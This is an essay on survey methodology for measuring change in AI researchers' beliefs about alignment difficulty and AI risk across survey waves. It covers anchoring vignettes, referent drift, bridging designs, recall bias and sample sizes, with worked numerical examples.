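Her personal a and b cancel out. A μ of 0.5 puts the target halfway between the two cases, and a μ above 1 puts it beyond B. This is more precise than five positions, but it's unstable when she rates the two cases similarly. If she rates A at 5 and B at 6, a one-point change in her rating of the target moves μ by a whole unit.

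### "Advanced AI" between two described systems

An alignment survey could ask respondents to rate, from 0 to 10, how hard it is to make each of three systems reliably do what its developers intend. System A can do day-long projects, system B can do month-long ones, and the third is "advanced AI". The table shows an imaginary respondent's ratings in wave 1 and three ways she might answer in wave 2.

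| | A | B | "Advanced AI" | Position | μ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave 1 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Wave 2: all three ratings rise | 3 | 7 | 6 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Wave 2: only "advanced AI" rises | 2 | 6 | 7 | 5 | 1.25 |
| Wave 2: only A and B rise | 4 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0.25 |

If all three ratings rise by a point, the rating for "advanced AI" is still three quarters of the way from A's to B's, so there is no sign that the respondent pictures a different system. She either now thinks alignment is harder at every level or has started giving higher numbers for the same difficulty.

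If a respondent's risk rating rises for "advanced AI" but not for the described systems, the most likely explanation is referent drift, meaning that she now pictures a different system when she reads the term. But she may have pictured a superintelligence both times and become more pessimistic only about that.

If a respondent's ratings of A and B both rise by two points but her answer to the usual survey question stays the same, she now considers both described systems harder to align, and her meaning of "advanced AI" has shifted towards A. The usual question alone would show no change.

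These readings assume that the respondent finds more capable systems harder to align. A respondent who rates A, the less capable system, as harder to align than B may really believe this, and treating her answer as a tie, as the original method would, then discards a real opinion. Organisers should report such answers separately, because a higher rating of "advanced AI" from her may mean that she pictures a less capable system.

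Question order also matters. King and colleagues recommended asking about the target before the examples. *Improving Anchoring Vignettes* (Hopkins and King, 2010) reports later experiments in which rating the examples first led respondents to define the scale in a common way, which Hopkins and King consider an advantage. In an alignment survey, though, this order might also change what people picture. Someone who has just read about day-long and month-long systems may assume that "advanced AI" means something beyond both. Organisers who want to learn what the term brings to mind unprompted should ask about it first. Paccagnella and Guidolin studied question order in a survey with both returning and new respondents, and expected asking about the target first to produce more instinctive answers. Even then, panel members may remember the descriptions from the previous wave.

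A survey could also ask people directly whether the system they pictured was more capable than B. Hopkins and King found that combining the examples and the target in a single comparison produced inconsistent and less informative answers. However, their respondents were comparing themselves with imaginary people, and AI researchers may find it easier to compare two machines. The direct question would be worth testing as a check on the positions, particularly for respondents who don't think difficulty rises with capability.

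### When the examples are a matter of opinion

The original method relies on each example case having a fixed level of whatever is being rated. Moses has very little say in government however people rate him, so if people rate him differently, they are using the scale differently. But nobody knows how hard system B would be to align, so a researcher's rating of it depends on her beliefs about alignment, which the survey is meant to measure, as well as on how she uses the scale.

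*Anchoring Vignettes* (2009), a guide to the method, says it clearly doesn't work in educational testing for a similar reason. Pupils' answers to a shared test question depend on what they know as well as how they interpret it, so the question can't serve as a neutral standard.

Applying the correction mechanically could therefore erase the change in belief that the organisers wanted to find. Suppose every researcher becomes more pessimistic about every system, as in the row where all three ratings rise. The correction would attribute the whole rise to the scale and report no change. The organisers should instead publish the ratings of A and B as their measure of belief, and use the position of "advanced AI" only to track which system people picture.

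Changes in how people use the scale could still create false trends. Asking for the probability of a described event would help, because 30% has a more stable meaning than "hard" or 6 out of 10.

Health researchers have also asked patients to rate the same examples twice. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* interprets a change in the average rating as a change in patients' frame of reference. If the average stays the same but individual ratings fluctuate, it treats the ratings as unreliable. In *Testing the construct validity of a health transition question*, patients' ratings of the examples changed little over time, which suggests their standards were fairly stable.

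Organisers of an AI panel could use the same check for unreliable ratings, but a change in the average rating would be harder to interpret because alignment methods improve. A lower rating for system B might be a correct response to new research.

### Response consistency and vignette equivalence

The method makes two assumptions. Response consistency means that each person uses the scale the same way for the examples and for the target. Vignette equivalence means that everyone perceives a given example as being at the same level, apart from random error, even if they use different words for that level.

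Bago d'Uva, Lindeboom and colleagues (2011), in *Slipping Anchor?*, tested both with data from a survey of older people in England. Respondents rated their own mobility and cognition, and also rated three imaginary people on each. The survey included memory tests and a timed walk, so the researchers could compare respondents' self-ratings with their performance.

The main tests rejected both assumptions for both cognition and mobility. A weaker test, which makes fewer demands on the data, rejected response consistency for mobility but not for cognition. The correction also slightly lowered the correlation between people's answers and the objective measures, from 0.508 to 0.459 for cognition and from 0.421 to 0.401 for mobility.

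More than 93% of respondents put the imaginary people in the expected order, or at least didn't reverse them. But the gaps they perceived between the examples varied with traits such as education. So even if nearly everyone rates month-long systems as harder than day-long ones, an organiser can't conclude that they all picture the same two systems.

Other studies have had mixed results. Bago d'Uva and colleagues cite one in which the correction brought reports of drinking closer to an objective measure, perhaps because drinking is a narrower concept than mobility. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* tested both assumptions among people aged 50 and over in eight African and Asian countries. Both assumptions failed in comparisons between countries, but vignette equivalence held within some countries. This is mildly encouraging for comparisons within one profession,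 although AI researchers come from many countries.

The correction can help even if its assumptions don't hold perfectly. Suppose a respondent's use of the scale adds two points to her rating of the target and 1.5 points to her ratings of the examples. Subtracting the distortion in the examples leaves an error of half a point instead of two. If her use of the scale instead lowers her ratings of the examples by one point, the correction increases the error to three. *Anchoring Vignettes* predicts that the correction will make things worse only in rare situations. The English results suggest that these situations may be more common, though memory tests and walking speed are also imperfect measures.

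Response consistency could fail in an alignment survey if people have a stake in one of the answers. Bago d'Uva and colleagues found that people under 65 who weren't working reported more trouble with memory and concentration than their test scores suggested, but didn't judge the imaginary people by the same standard. They may have wanted to justify not working. Similarly, an employee of an AI company might play down the difficulty of aligning the "advanced AI" her company is trying to build, while rating an imaginary system frankly. As with nonresponse, this bias would distort the trend only if it changed between waves.

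The English study also suggests a simple check on vignette equivalence. If people read both descriptions as they did before, and their beliefs haven't changed at only one level, the gap between the ratings of A and B should stay about the same from wave to wave. If the gap changes, the organisers should find out why. An unchanged gap is less informative, because the meaning of both descriptions could have shifted together.

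### When a description comes true

The biggest threat to vignette equivalence in AI surveys is that a system that sounds fictional in one wave may be a familiar product in the next. Take "a program that can discuss any subject and write working software from a one-paragraph request". A respondent in 2016 had to imagine everything else about it, and might have included goals of its own and a wish to escape human control. A respondent in 2026 would probably think of the assistant on her laptop.

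Suppose she rates the program's alignment difficulty at 5 in 2016 and 2 in 2026. She rates a second, far more capable system at 8 both times, and "advanced AI" at 6 both times. By the formula, "advanced AI" moves from one third to two thirds of the way between the examples. This looks like drift towards a more capable system, although she pictures the same system both times. The five-position version avoids this error, because "advanced AI" stays in position 3.

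Her lower rating of the program could also reflect a change in belief. She may have pictured much the same thing in 2016 and since learned that such programs are easier to control than she feared. Researchers can't tell from her ratings whether this happened or whether she pictured an imaginary villain in 2016 and a chatbot later. This is the original problem on a smaller scale, since even a short description rules out many of the systems that "advanced AI" could mean.

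A fuller description leaves respondents less to assume. It could include, for example, whether the program acts only when asked and whether it can do anything outside the conversation. But extra details can also mislead people. When King and colleagues tried describing a very healthy person as someone who can run 20 kilometres, some people in sub-Saharan Africa thought anyone who would even consider running so far must be peculiar, and so less healthy. The researchers discovered this only through in-depth interviews. Think-aloud tests could reveal similar assumptions about AI systems.

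Survey designers could also retire an example once it becomes an everyday product. King and colleagues suggest that each example need cover only a few years, as long as overlapping examples link the whole series. A survey could use day-long and month-long systems in waves 1 and 2, then month-long and year-long systems in wave 3. The month-long system would connect the two pairs. However, each new link adds error, and the month-long system may also become familiar before the series ends.

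### Named models as examples

Organisers could avoid descriptions by asking about "a system like GPT-4". Most AI researchers have used GPT-4 or read about it, so they have less to imagine. Its capabilities also don't grow as newer models come out. The organisers should still name an exact version, since OpenAI released several, and drop the word "like", which could mean a similar design or only similar abilities.

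However, existing models are much less capable than the systems that worry many researchers most. If the two examples were GPT-4 and a somewhat newer model, almost everyone who pictures a future system would rate "advanced AI" as harder than both. They would be in position 5 in every wave, even if the system they pictured changed from one slightly better than today's to a superintelligence. *Anchoring Vignettes* advises spacing the examples evenly across the range of answers that people give about the target, because extreme examples add little information.

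Hindsight also changes how people judge a named model. In early 2023, a researcher might have given GPT-4 a 2% chance of causing more than $1 billion of damage by deliberately doing something forbidden. After years of use without such a disaster, she would probably say 0%. She has learned how one model turned out, but much less about systems that nobody has built. Her opinion of OpenAI could also affect her answer. If the company were caught hiding a serious safety problem, she might rate all its models as harder to align, even those the problem never affected.

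An old model may be useful for checking whether respondents' use of the scale has changed, because opinions about it have had time to settle. Suppose they rate the difficulty of aligning GPT-4 at 2 in one wave and 3 in the next, although nobody has learned anything new about it. They are probably giving higher numbers for the same difficulty. If their rating of a described system that can do month-long tasks rises from 5 to 7 between the same waves, about one of those two points may come from this shift, and the other could be a change in belief. This estimate assumes that the shift is the same size for both systems and that people still read the description as they did before.

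## Introducing fixed wording into a running survey

Changing a question in a running survey can itself create a false trend. In 1986, reading scores in the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which tracks what American pupils know, fell after changes to the test's design. Education Week (1988) reported that a study group agreed with a review that found no drop in achievement. But an unchanged test gets worse at measuring what pupils currently learn, as Ho (2022) points out in *Measuring Change in a Changing World*.

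Organisers of an alignment survey can ask both the old question and a new one for a few waves.

### The procedure

1. Keep the old question word for word, in the same place in the questionnaire. This continues the old series, although its trend still mixes belief change with referent drift.
2. Give a random half of respondents a question about described systems first. The difference between the halves is today's gap between the wordings, and the answers about several levels of capability give today's difficulty curve.
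3. Straight after the old question, ask respondents which system they pictured. This shows the mix of systems behind this wave's answers.
4. Put the questions to some people who answered an earlier wave. This separates changes within people from changes in who takes part.
5. Publish the exact wording of every version, so that other analysts can check whether it changed.

At first, the new question should differ from the old one only in how it describes the system. If the old question asks about human extinction, the new one should too. If the organisers also changed the outcome to $1 billion of damage in the same wave, nobody could tell which change had affected the answers. Ho suggests that NAEP could stagger major changes and test each one separately.

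Because reading the descriptions can change what "advanced AI" brings to mind, half the respondents should answer the old question, say what they pictured, and then read the descriptions. The other half should start with the descriptions and answer the old question last. The organisers can then compare each half's first answers. If the old question averages 38% when it comes first and 42% when it comes last, the descriptions have raised the answers by four points, and only the 38% belongs in the old series. According to Pew Research Center, researchers who find a significant order effect typically report only the answers of people who received the item first.

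To find out which system respondents pictured, researchers could ask, "Which of these comes closest to what you had in mind when you answered?" The options could be: the best system available today; a system that can do day-long projects (A); one that can do month-long projects (B); one that can do year-long projects (C); something more capable than C; several of these; and no particular system. Without the last option, people who had nothing specific in mind would have to make something up.

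A few interviews can show whether these options match what researchers mean by "advanced AI" before the organisers commit to a list. The interviews could follow the method in *Using a retrospective pretest instead of a conventional pretest is replacing biases* (Taminiau-Bloem, Schwartz and colleagues, 2015), in which 24 cancer patients thought aloud while answering questions about their health and quality of life. The interviewers also asked what the key phrase in a question meant to them and why they hadn't chosen the neighbouring answer.

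The organisers can also check whether what respondents say they pictured explains their answers to the old question. Suppose the average risk estimates are 20% for A, 35% for B and 50% for C, and 20% of respondents say they pictured A, 40% B and 40% C. The average answer to the old question should then be about 0.2 × 20 + 0.4 × 35 + 0.4 × 50 = 38%. If it is 30% instead, people may be misreporting what they pictured, or the old wording may affect their answers in some other way.

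Re-asking earlier respondents works only if the organisers don't change the wording at the same time. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) re-surveyed 49 of the 2016 AI Impacts respondents in 2019. Their date for an even chance of HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, although the change wasn't statistically significant. New respondents gave 2060. The returning group got the 2016 definition, while the new group got an easier one, which requires machines to outperform the median paid human at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. The 16-year difference between the groups could therefore come from the people or the definitions. Randomly splitting each group between the two definitions would have separated these explanations, although not precisely with so few people.

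Returning respondents may also repeat an old answer to seem consistent, which could hide a change in belief. *Memory Effects in Online Panel Surveys* (Rettig and Struminskaya, 2023) found that some members of a German panel remembered their answers from the previous wave. Repeated answers are less of a problem when waves are a year or more apart.

Even careful organisers need to publish the wording, because they can change it by accident. *An Addendum about unintentional GSS wording changes* (Rosenfeld, 2023) describes a case in the long-running General Social Survey, which first asked American adults about same-sex marriage in 1988. Rosenfeld had already used the same-sex marriage variable in several publications when he noticed what looked like a new split in the 2021 and 2022 data.

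Intentional changes can mislead readers too. The Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) explains that the bureau used to ask businesses whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it changed the wording to "in any business function", which is much broader. Anyone who joined the two series without knowing about the change would probably overestimate how fast businesses were adopting AI.

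### Why one bridging wave isn't enough

Suppose the old question averaged 30% in the last wave and averages 38% in this one, while the new question gives 35% for system B. Because the old question's average is now three points higher than the figure for B, the organisers might be tempted to subtract three points from the earlier 30% and report that the risk estimate for B rose from 27% to 35%.

But shifting a series doesn't change its slope. Whatever the gap is today, this method will show the estimate for B rising by the same eight points as the old question's average. It assumes that the gap was the same in the earlier wave, which the organisers don't know. If earlier respondents pictured weaker systems, the gap was different then. Ho likewise criticises charts that draw staggered points across a break in a series, because they imply that a simple shift can join the two parts.

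Ho calls a study that runs the old and new versions of a survey in one wave a silver bridge, and one that runs both in two waves a gold bridge. In 2004, NAEP ran both versions of its long-term test, with about 14,000 students per subject taking the old one. A silver bridge like this measures the gap between the versions well at one date, but a gold bridge is needed to show whether the gap changes.

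Suppose that in the next wave the answer to the old question rises from 38% to 44%, but the answer for system B rises only from 35% to 36%. The gap between them has grown by five points. Respondents may have started to picture more capable systems, or they may have become more pessimistic about system C but not about B. The answers about C, and the answers to the question about which system respondents pictured, would help the organisers distinguish between these explanations.

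A gap can also stay the same for years. Schuman and Scott (1989) compared two wording experiments that the General Social Survey ran in 1974 and repeated in 1982. The wording affected answers equally in both years, so either version showed a similar trend. But these experiments varied the response format, for example by offering or omitting a "don't know" option, so they don't show that a gap would stay stable when one wording leaves people to picture a system for themselves.

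The gap between two wordings can also appear to move because of chance. Morgan (2024), in *An Experiment on Gender-Neutral Wording Changes for the Free Expression Items*, reports a split ballot in the General Social Survey. One version asked whether "a Muslim clergyman" who preaches hatred of the United States should be allowed to give a speech, and the other asked about "an Islamic religious leader". The new wording lowered support by 0.6 percentage points in 2021 and by 6.3 points in 2022. The standard errors were 2.4 and 3.9 points, so the 5.7-point change had a standard error of about 4.6 points and could easily be due to chance. In an AI survey, a change like that could easily be mistaken for referent drift. The equivalent gap for a Communist speaker moved in the opposite direction, from −3.7 to +0.4 points. The survey ran the experiment a third time in 2024, before a planned switch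 to the new wording.

### How far earlier beliefs could have moved

The organisers can't find out exactly what earlier respondents pictured, but they can work out how much beliefs changed under different assumptions about it. In the notation of the decomposition, w₁(c) is the share of earlier respondents who pictured a system of capability c, and p₂(c) is today's risk estimate for that system. The belief term, with the earlier wave as the base, simplifies to

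belief change = Σ w₁(c) × p₂(c) − average₁

The sum is what today's respondents would say about the systems that earlier respondents pictured, and average₁ is what the earlier respondents said. The organisers already have average₁ and get p₂(c) from the new question, so they only have to make assumptions about which systems the earlier respondents pictured.

With today's estimates of 20%, 35% and 50% and an earlier average of 30%, the results are:

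| Assumed pictures in the earlier wave | Today's estimate for that mix | Change in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone pictured A | 20% | −10 points |
| Half A, half B | 27.5% | −2.5 points |
| Everyone pictured B | 35% | +5 points |
| Same mix as today (20% A, 40% B, 40% C) | 38% | +8 points |
| Everyone pictured C | 50% | +20 points |

The series is usually read as showing that researchers became eight points more pessimistic, which is correct if the mix of what respondents pictured hasn't changed. If the organisers think that at least half of the earlier respondents pictured B and the rest pictured A, the change in belief lies between −2.5 and +5 points. That range includes zero, so they couldn't report that researchers had become more pessimistic unless they had good reason to think that more than two thirds had pictured B.

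Some evidence can narrow the range. AI Impacts asks a random subset of respondents for open-ended comments after some questions, and people may have mentioned specific systems there. The capabilities of the best systems at the time are weaker evidence, since many respondents may have pictured hypothetical systems. The organisers should write down the range they consider plausible before they see the new results, so that they can't choose a range that gives the most interesting trend.

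The uncertainty is wider than the table suggests, because pessimists and optimists may picture different systems. Suppose half of today's respondents are optimists who give 10% for A and 20% for B, and the other half are pessimists who give 30% and 50%, so the averages are still 20% and 35%. If a similar group of earlier respondents was evenly divided between A and B, today's estimate for that mix would be 30% if the pessimists pictured B and 25% if the optimists did. The average curve gives 27.5% in both cases. Allowing for this difference lowers the bottom of the range from −2.5 to −5 points.

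Sampling error also affects both ends of the range. If today's estimate and the earlier average each have a standard error of 1.5 points, the 95% margin of error at each end is about four points. Even a wide range is more informative than a precise trend that relies on an unstated assumption about what people pictured.

### Asking people what they used to picture

Asking returning respondents what "advanced AI" meant to them last time would be simpler, but they may not remember accurately. Health researchers use a retrospective rating, the "then-test", that relies on the same kind of memory, and the evidence on it is discouraging.

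In *Response shift, recall bias and their effect on measuring change* (2010), McPhail and Haines asked 101 older hospital patients to rate their health from 0 to 100 soon after admission and again just before discharge. The average rating rose 9.3 points, from 63.2 to 72.5. At discharge, the patients also re-rated their health at admission, averaging 45.7, which implies an improvement of almost 27 points.

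The patients then tried to remember their original rating. Their average answer was 47.5, about 16 points too low. McPhail and Haines attribute much of the disagreement between the two measures of improvement to faulty memory. However, patients answered the memory question straight after re-rating their earlier health, so some may have repeated the number they had just given. Either way, most had been in hospital for only a few weeks, far less than the usual gap between survey waves.

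Taminiau-Bloem and colleagues studied what patients were thinking about when they answered. Of 162 retrospective answers, only 60 matched the original answer in both the period the patient considered and the way they described their health at that time. The median gap between interviews was 46 days. In one interview, a woman first explained "tired" as a loss of energy, but when she answered the retrospective question, she explained it as being out of balance. If people can redefine an everyday word within one interview, they may not reliably remember what "advanced AI" meant to them in an earlier survey.

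The patients at the hospital exaggerated how much they had changed, but people can also underestimate change. *From Primary to Presidency* describes a study that followed 602 US citizens through the 2016 presidential election. Those who changed their opinion of a candidate remembered their earlier views as closer to their current ones than they had been. A researcher who made the same mistake would report that she had always pictured the kind of system she pictures now, which would hide drift.

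Asking directly whether people's idea of advanced AI has changed would be even worse. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) shows that people often answer such questions by reporting their current attitude. In one experiment, 87% of Democrats said that an accusation of sexual misconduct made them less likely to support a Republican politician. A randomised comparison found almost no effect among Democrats, but a drop of two points on a seven-point scale among Republicans, most of whom said the accusation made no difference. Similarly, a researcher might say that her idea of advanced AI has become more ambitious when she means that she is impressed by current systems.

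Graham and Coppock recommend asking people for their current attitude and then, separately, what it would have been without the information. This reduced the errors, but Republicans still reported only about half the effect the experiment found.

Retrospective answers can be reasonably accurate. In *Assessment of two different types of bias affecting the results*, medical students' retrospective ratings of their own performance were only slightly more pessimistic than their original ones. But past performance is probably easier to remember than what a vague survey phrase brought to mind.

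Organisers shouldn't use respondents' recall of what they pictured in earlier waves to correct an old series, but they can start testing how accurate such recall is. They can ask respondents in this wave what they picture when they read "advanced AI", and ask returning respondents in the next wave to recall their answer. The organisers can then compare the two answers.

### How many people this takes

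Suppose the organisers want an 80% chance of detecting a six-point difference between two wordings, using a two-sided test at the 5% level. If the standard deviation of the answers is 25 points, the number of people they need for each wording is

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 25² / 6² ≈ 273

The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance test and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. To test whether the gap changed between two waves, the organisers must compare four averages instead of two, which doubles the number of people they need in each group.

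Researchers need far fewer people if everyone answers both questions, because each person's general optimism or pessimism mostly cancels out when one answer is subtracted from the other. If the two answers correlate at 0.7, the 2 in the formula becomes 2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.6.

| What the organisers compare | People needed |
|---|---|
| Two wordings, different people | 273 per wording |
| The gap in two waves, different people | About 545 per wording in each wave |
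| Two wordings, same people | 82 in total |
| The gap in two waves, each person answering both wordings | About 164 per wave |

Asking each person both questions allows smaller samples, but people may adjust their second answer to fit their first. The two answers may also correlate at less than 0.7, and with a correlation of 0.5 the required sample would rise from 82 to 137. When half the sample gets each question first, as in the procedure above, the organisers can compare first answers between the halves and compare each person's two answers. If these two comparisons give very different results, the order probably matters.

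The 2023 AI Impacts survey, the largest in the series, could support any of these designs. Its general question about extinction received enough answers for about 660 per wording. The same question received 149 answers in 2022. If those had been split evenly between wordings, a difference would have needed to be at least 11 or 12 points for the survey to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

Most of these people aren't alignment researchers. When AI Impacts asked how much thought people had given to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, 10.3% described it as a particular interest. AI Impacts uses this as a rough upper limit on the share of respondents from the AI safety community. That would be at most about 286 of the 2,778 respondents in 2023, or 143 for each wording if they all answered the question.

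Surveys that focus more closely on alignment are smaller still. Severin Field's survey had 111 AI experts, and CaML's research panel had 14. Field could have reliably detected a difference of about 13 points between two wordings if each half of his sample had answered a different one, or about five points if everyone had answered both. A survey of alignment researchers should therefore usually ask everyone both wordings, in random order.

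Detecting a two-point difference between wordings, about the size of the 2024 rise in the mean answer on extinction, takes about 2,450 people per wording, nine times as many as detecting a six-point difference. If a small survey finds no significant drift, the organiser can conclude only that any drift probably wasn't large.

### When real systems reach a described level

Once companies build systems at the level a survey question describes, respondents judge products they know, so their answers are hard to compare with earlier ones.

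A capability level could soon stop being hypothetical. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, AI systems would go from day-long to month-long projects in about 19 months and reach year-long ones after another 15. The organisers should therefore include several levels from the start, including at least one that they don't expect any system to reach for several waves. Otherwise, they will have to add a new level just as the old one stops being hypothetical, and they'll have no earlier answers to compare it with.

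Researchers won't agree on when a level has been reached, as the Cybernews poll on AGI suggests. After each risk estimate, the organisers can ask whether a system at that level already exists. They should also set their own rule in advance for deciding when a level has been reached, such as the date on which an independent evaluator first confirms that a public model meets the description. Once the rule is met, they should report that level separately and keep asking about it for at least one more wave to see whether experience with real systems changed people's estimates.

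Combining the levels into one average can create a new false trend. Suppose the estimates for A, B and C are 20%, 35% and 50%, which average 35%. Companies then build systems at level A and use them for a year without a disaster, and respondents lower their estimate for A to 11%. The average falls to 32%, although nobody has changed their mind about the more capable systems.

If the organisers want a single index, they can use only the levels that are still hypothetical in both waves. Here, the answers about B and C didn't change, so the index wouldn't either. If they add a more capable system D in the next wave, it should affect the index only from the following wave, when they have two sets of answers to compare. Ho compares this to measuring inflation, where a price index can replace rotary phones with mobile phones without anyone checking what a rotary phone costs today.

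After enough replacements, the index no longer measures opinion about any particular system. Ho thinks it's worth giving up some consistency to measure overall progress in education. This trade-off is harder to justify for alignment, where readers often want to know about systems at a particular level. Reports should therefore present the separate series first and the index as a summary.

### A checklist for reporting a trend

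- State whether the trend is about a system of fixed capability, the best system of the day, or whatever respondents pictured.
- Print the exact wording for each wave, including definitions and the questions that came just before.
- Draw the old and new questions as separate lines, and don't shift one to meet the other.
- For the old series, use only answers from people who hadn't yet read the new descriptions.
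- Give the response rate, the number of answers to each version and a confidence interval for every change.
- Report what respondents said they pictured, including how many had no particular system in mind.
- For waves without that information, give the range of possible belief change and the assumptions behind it.
- Report each level of capability separately, and mark when real systems reached it.
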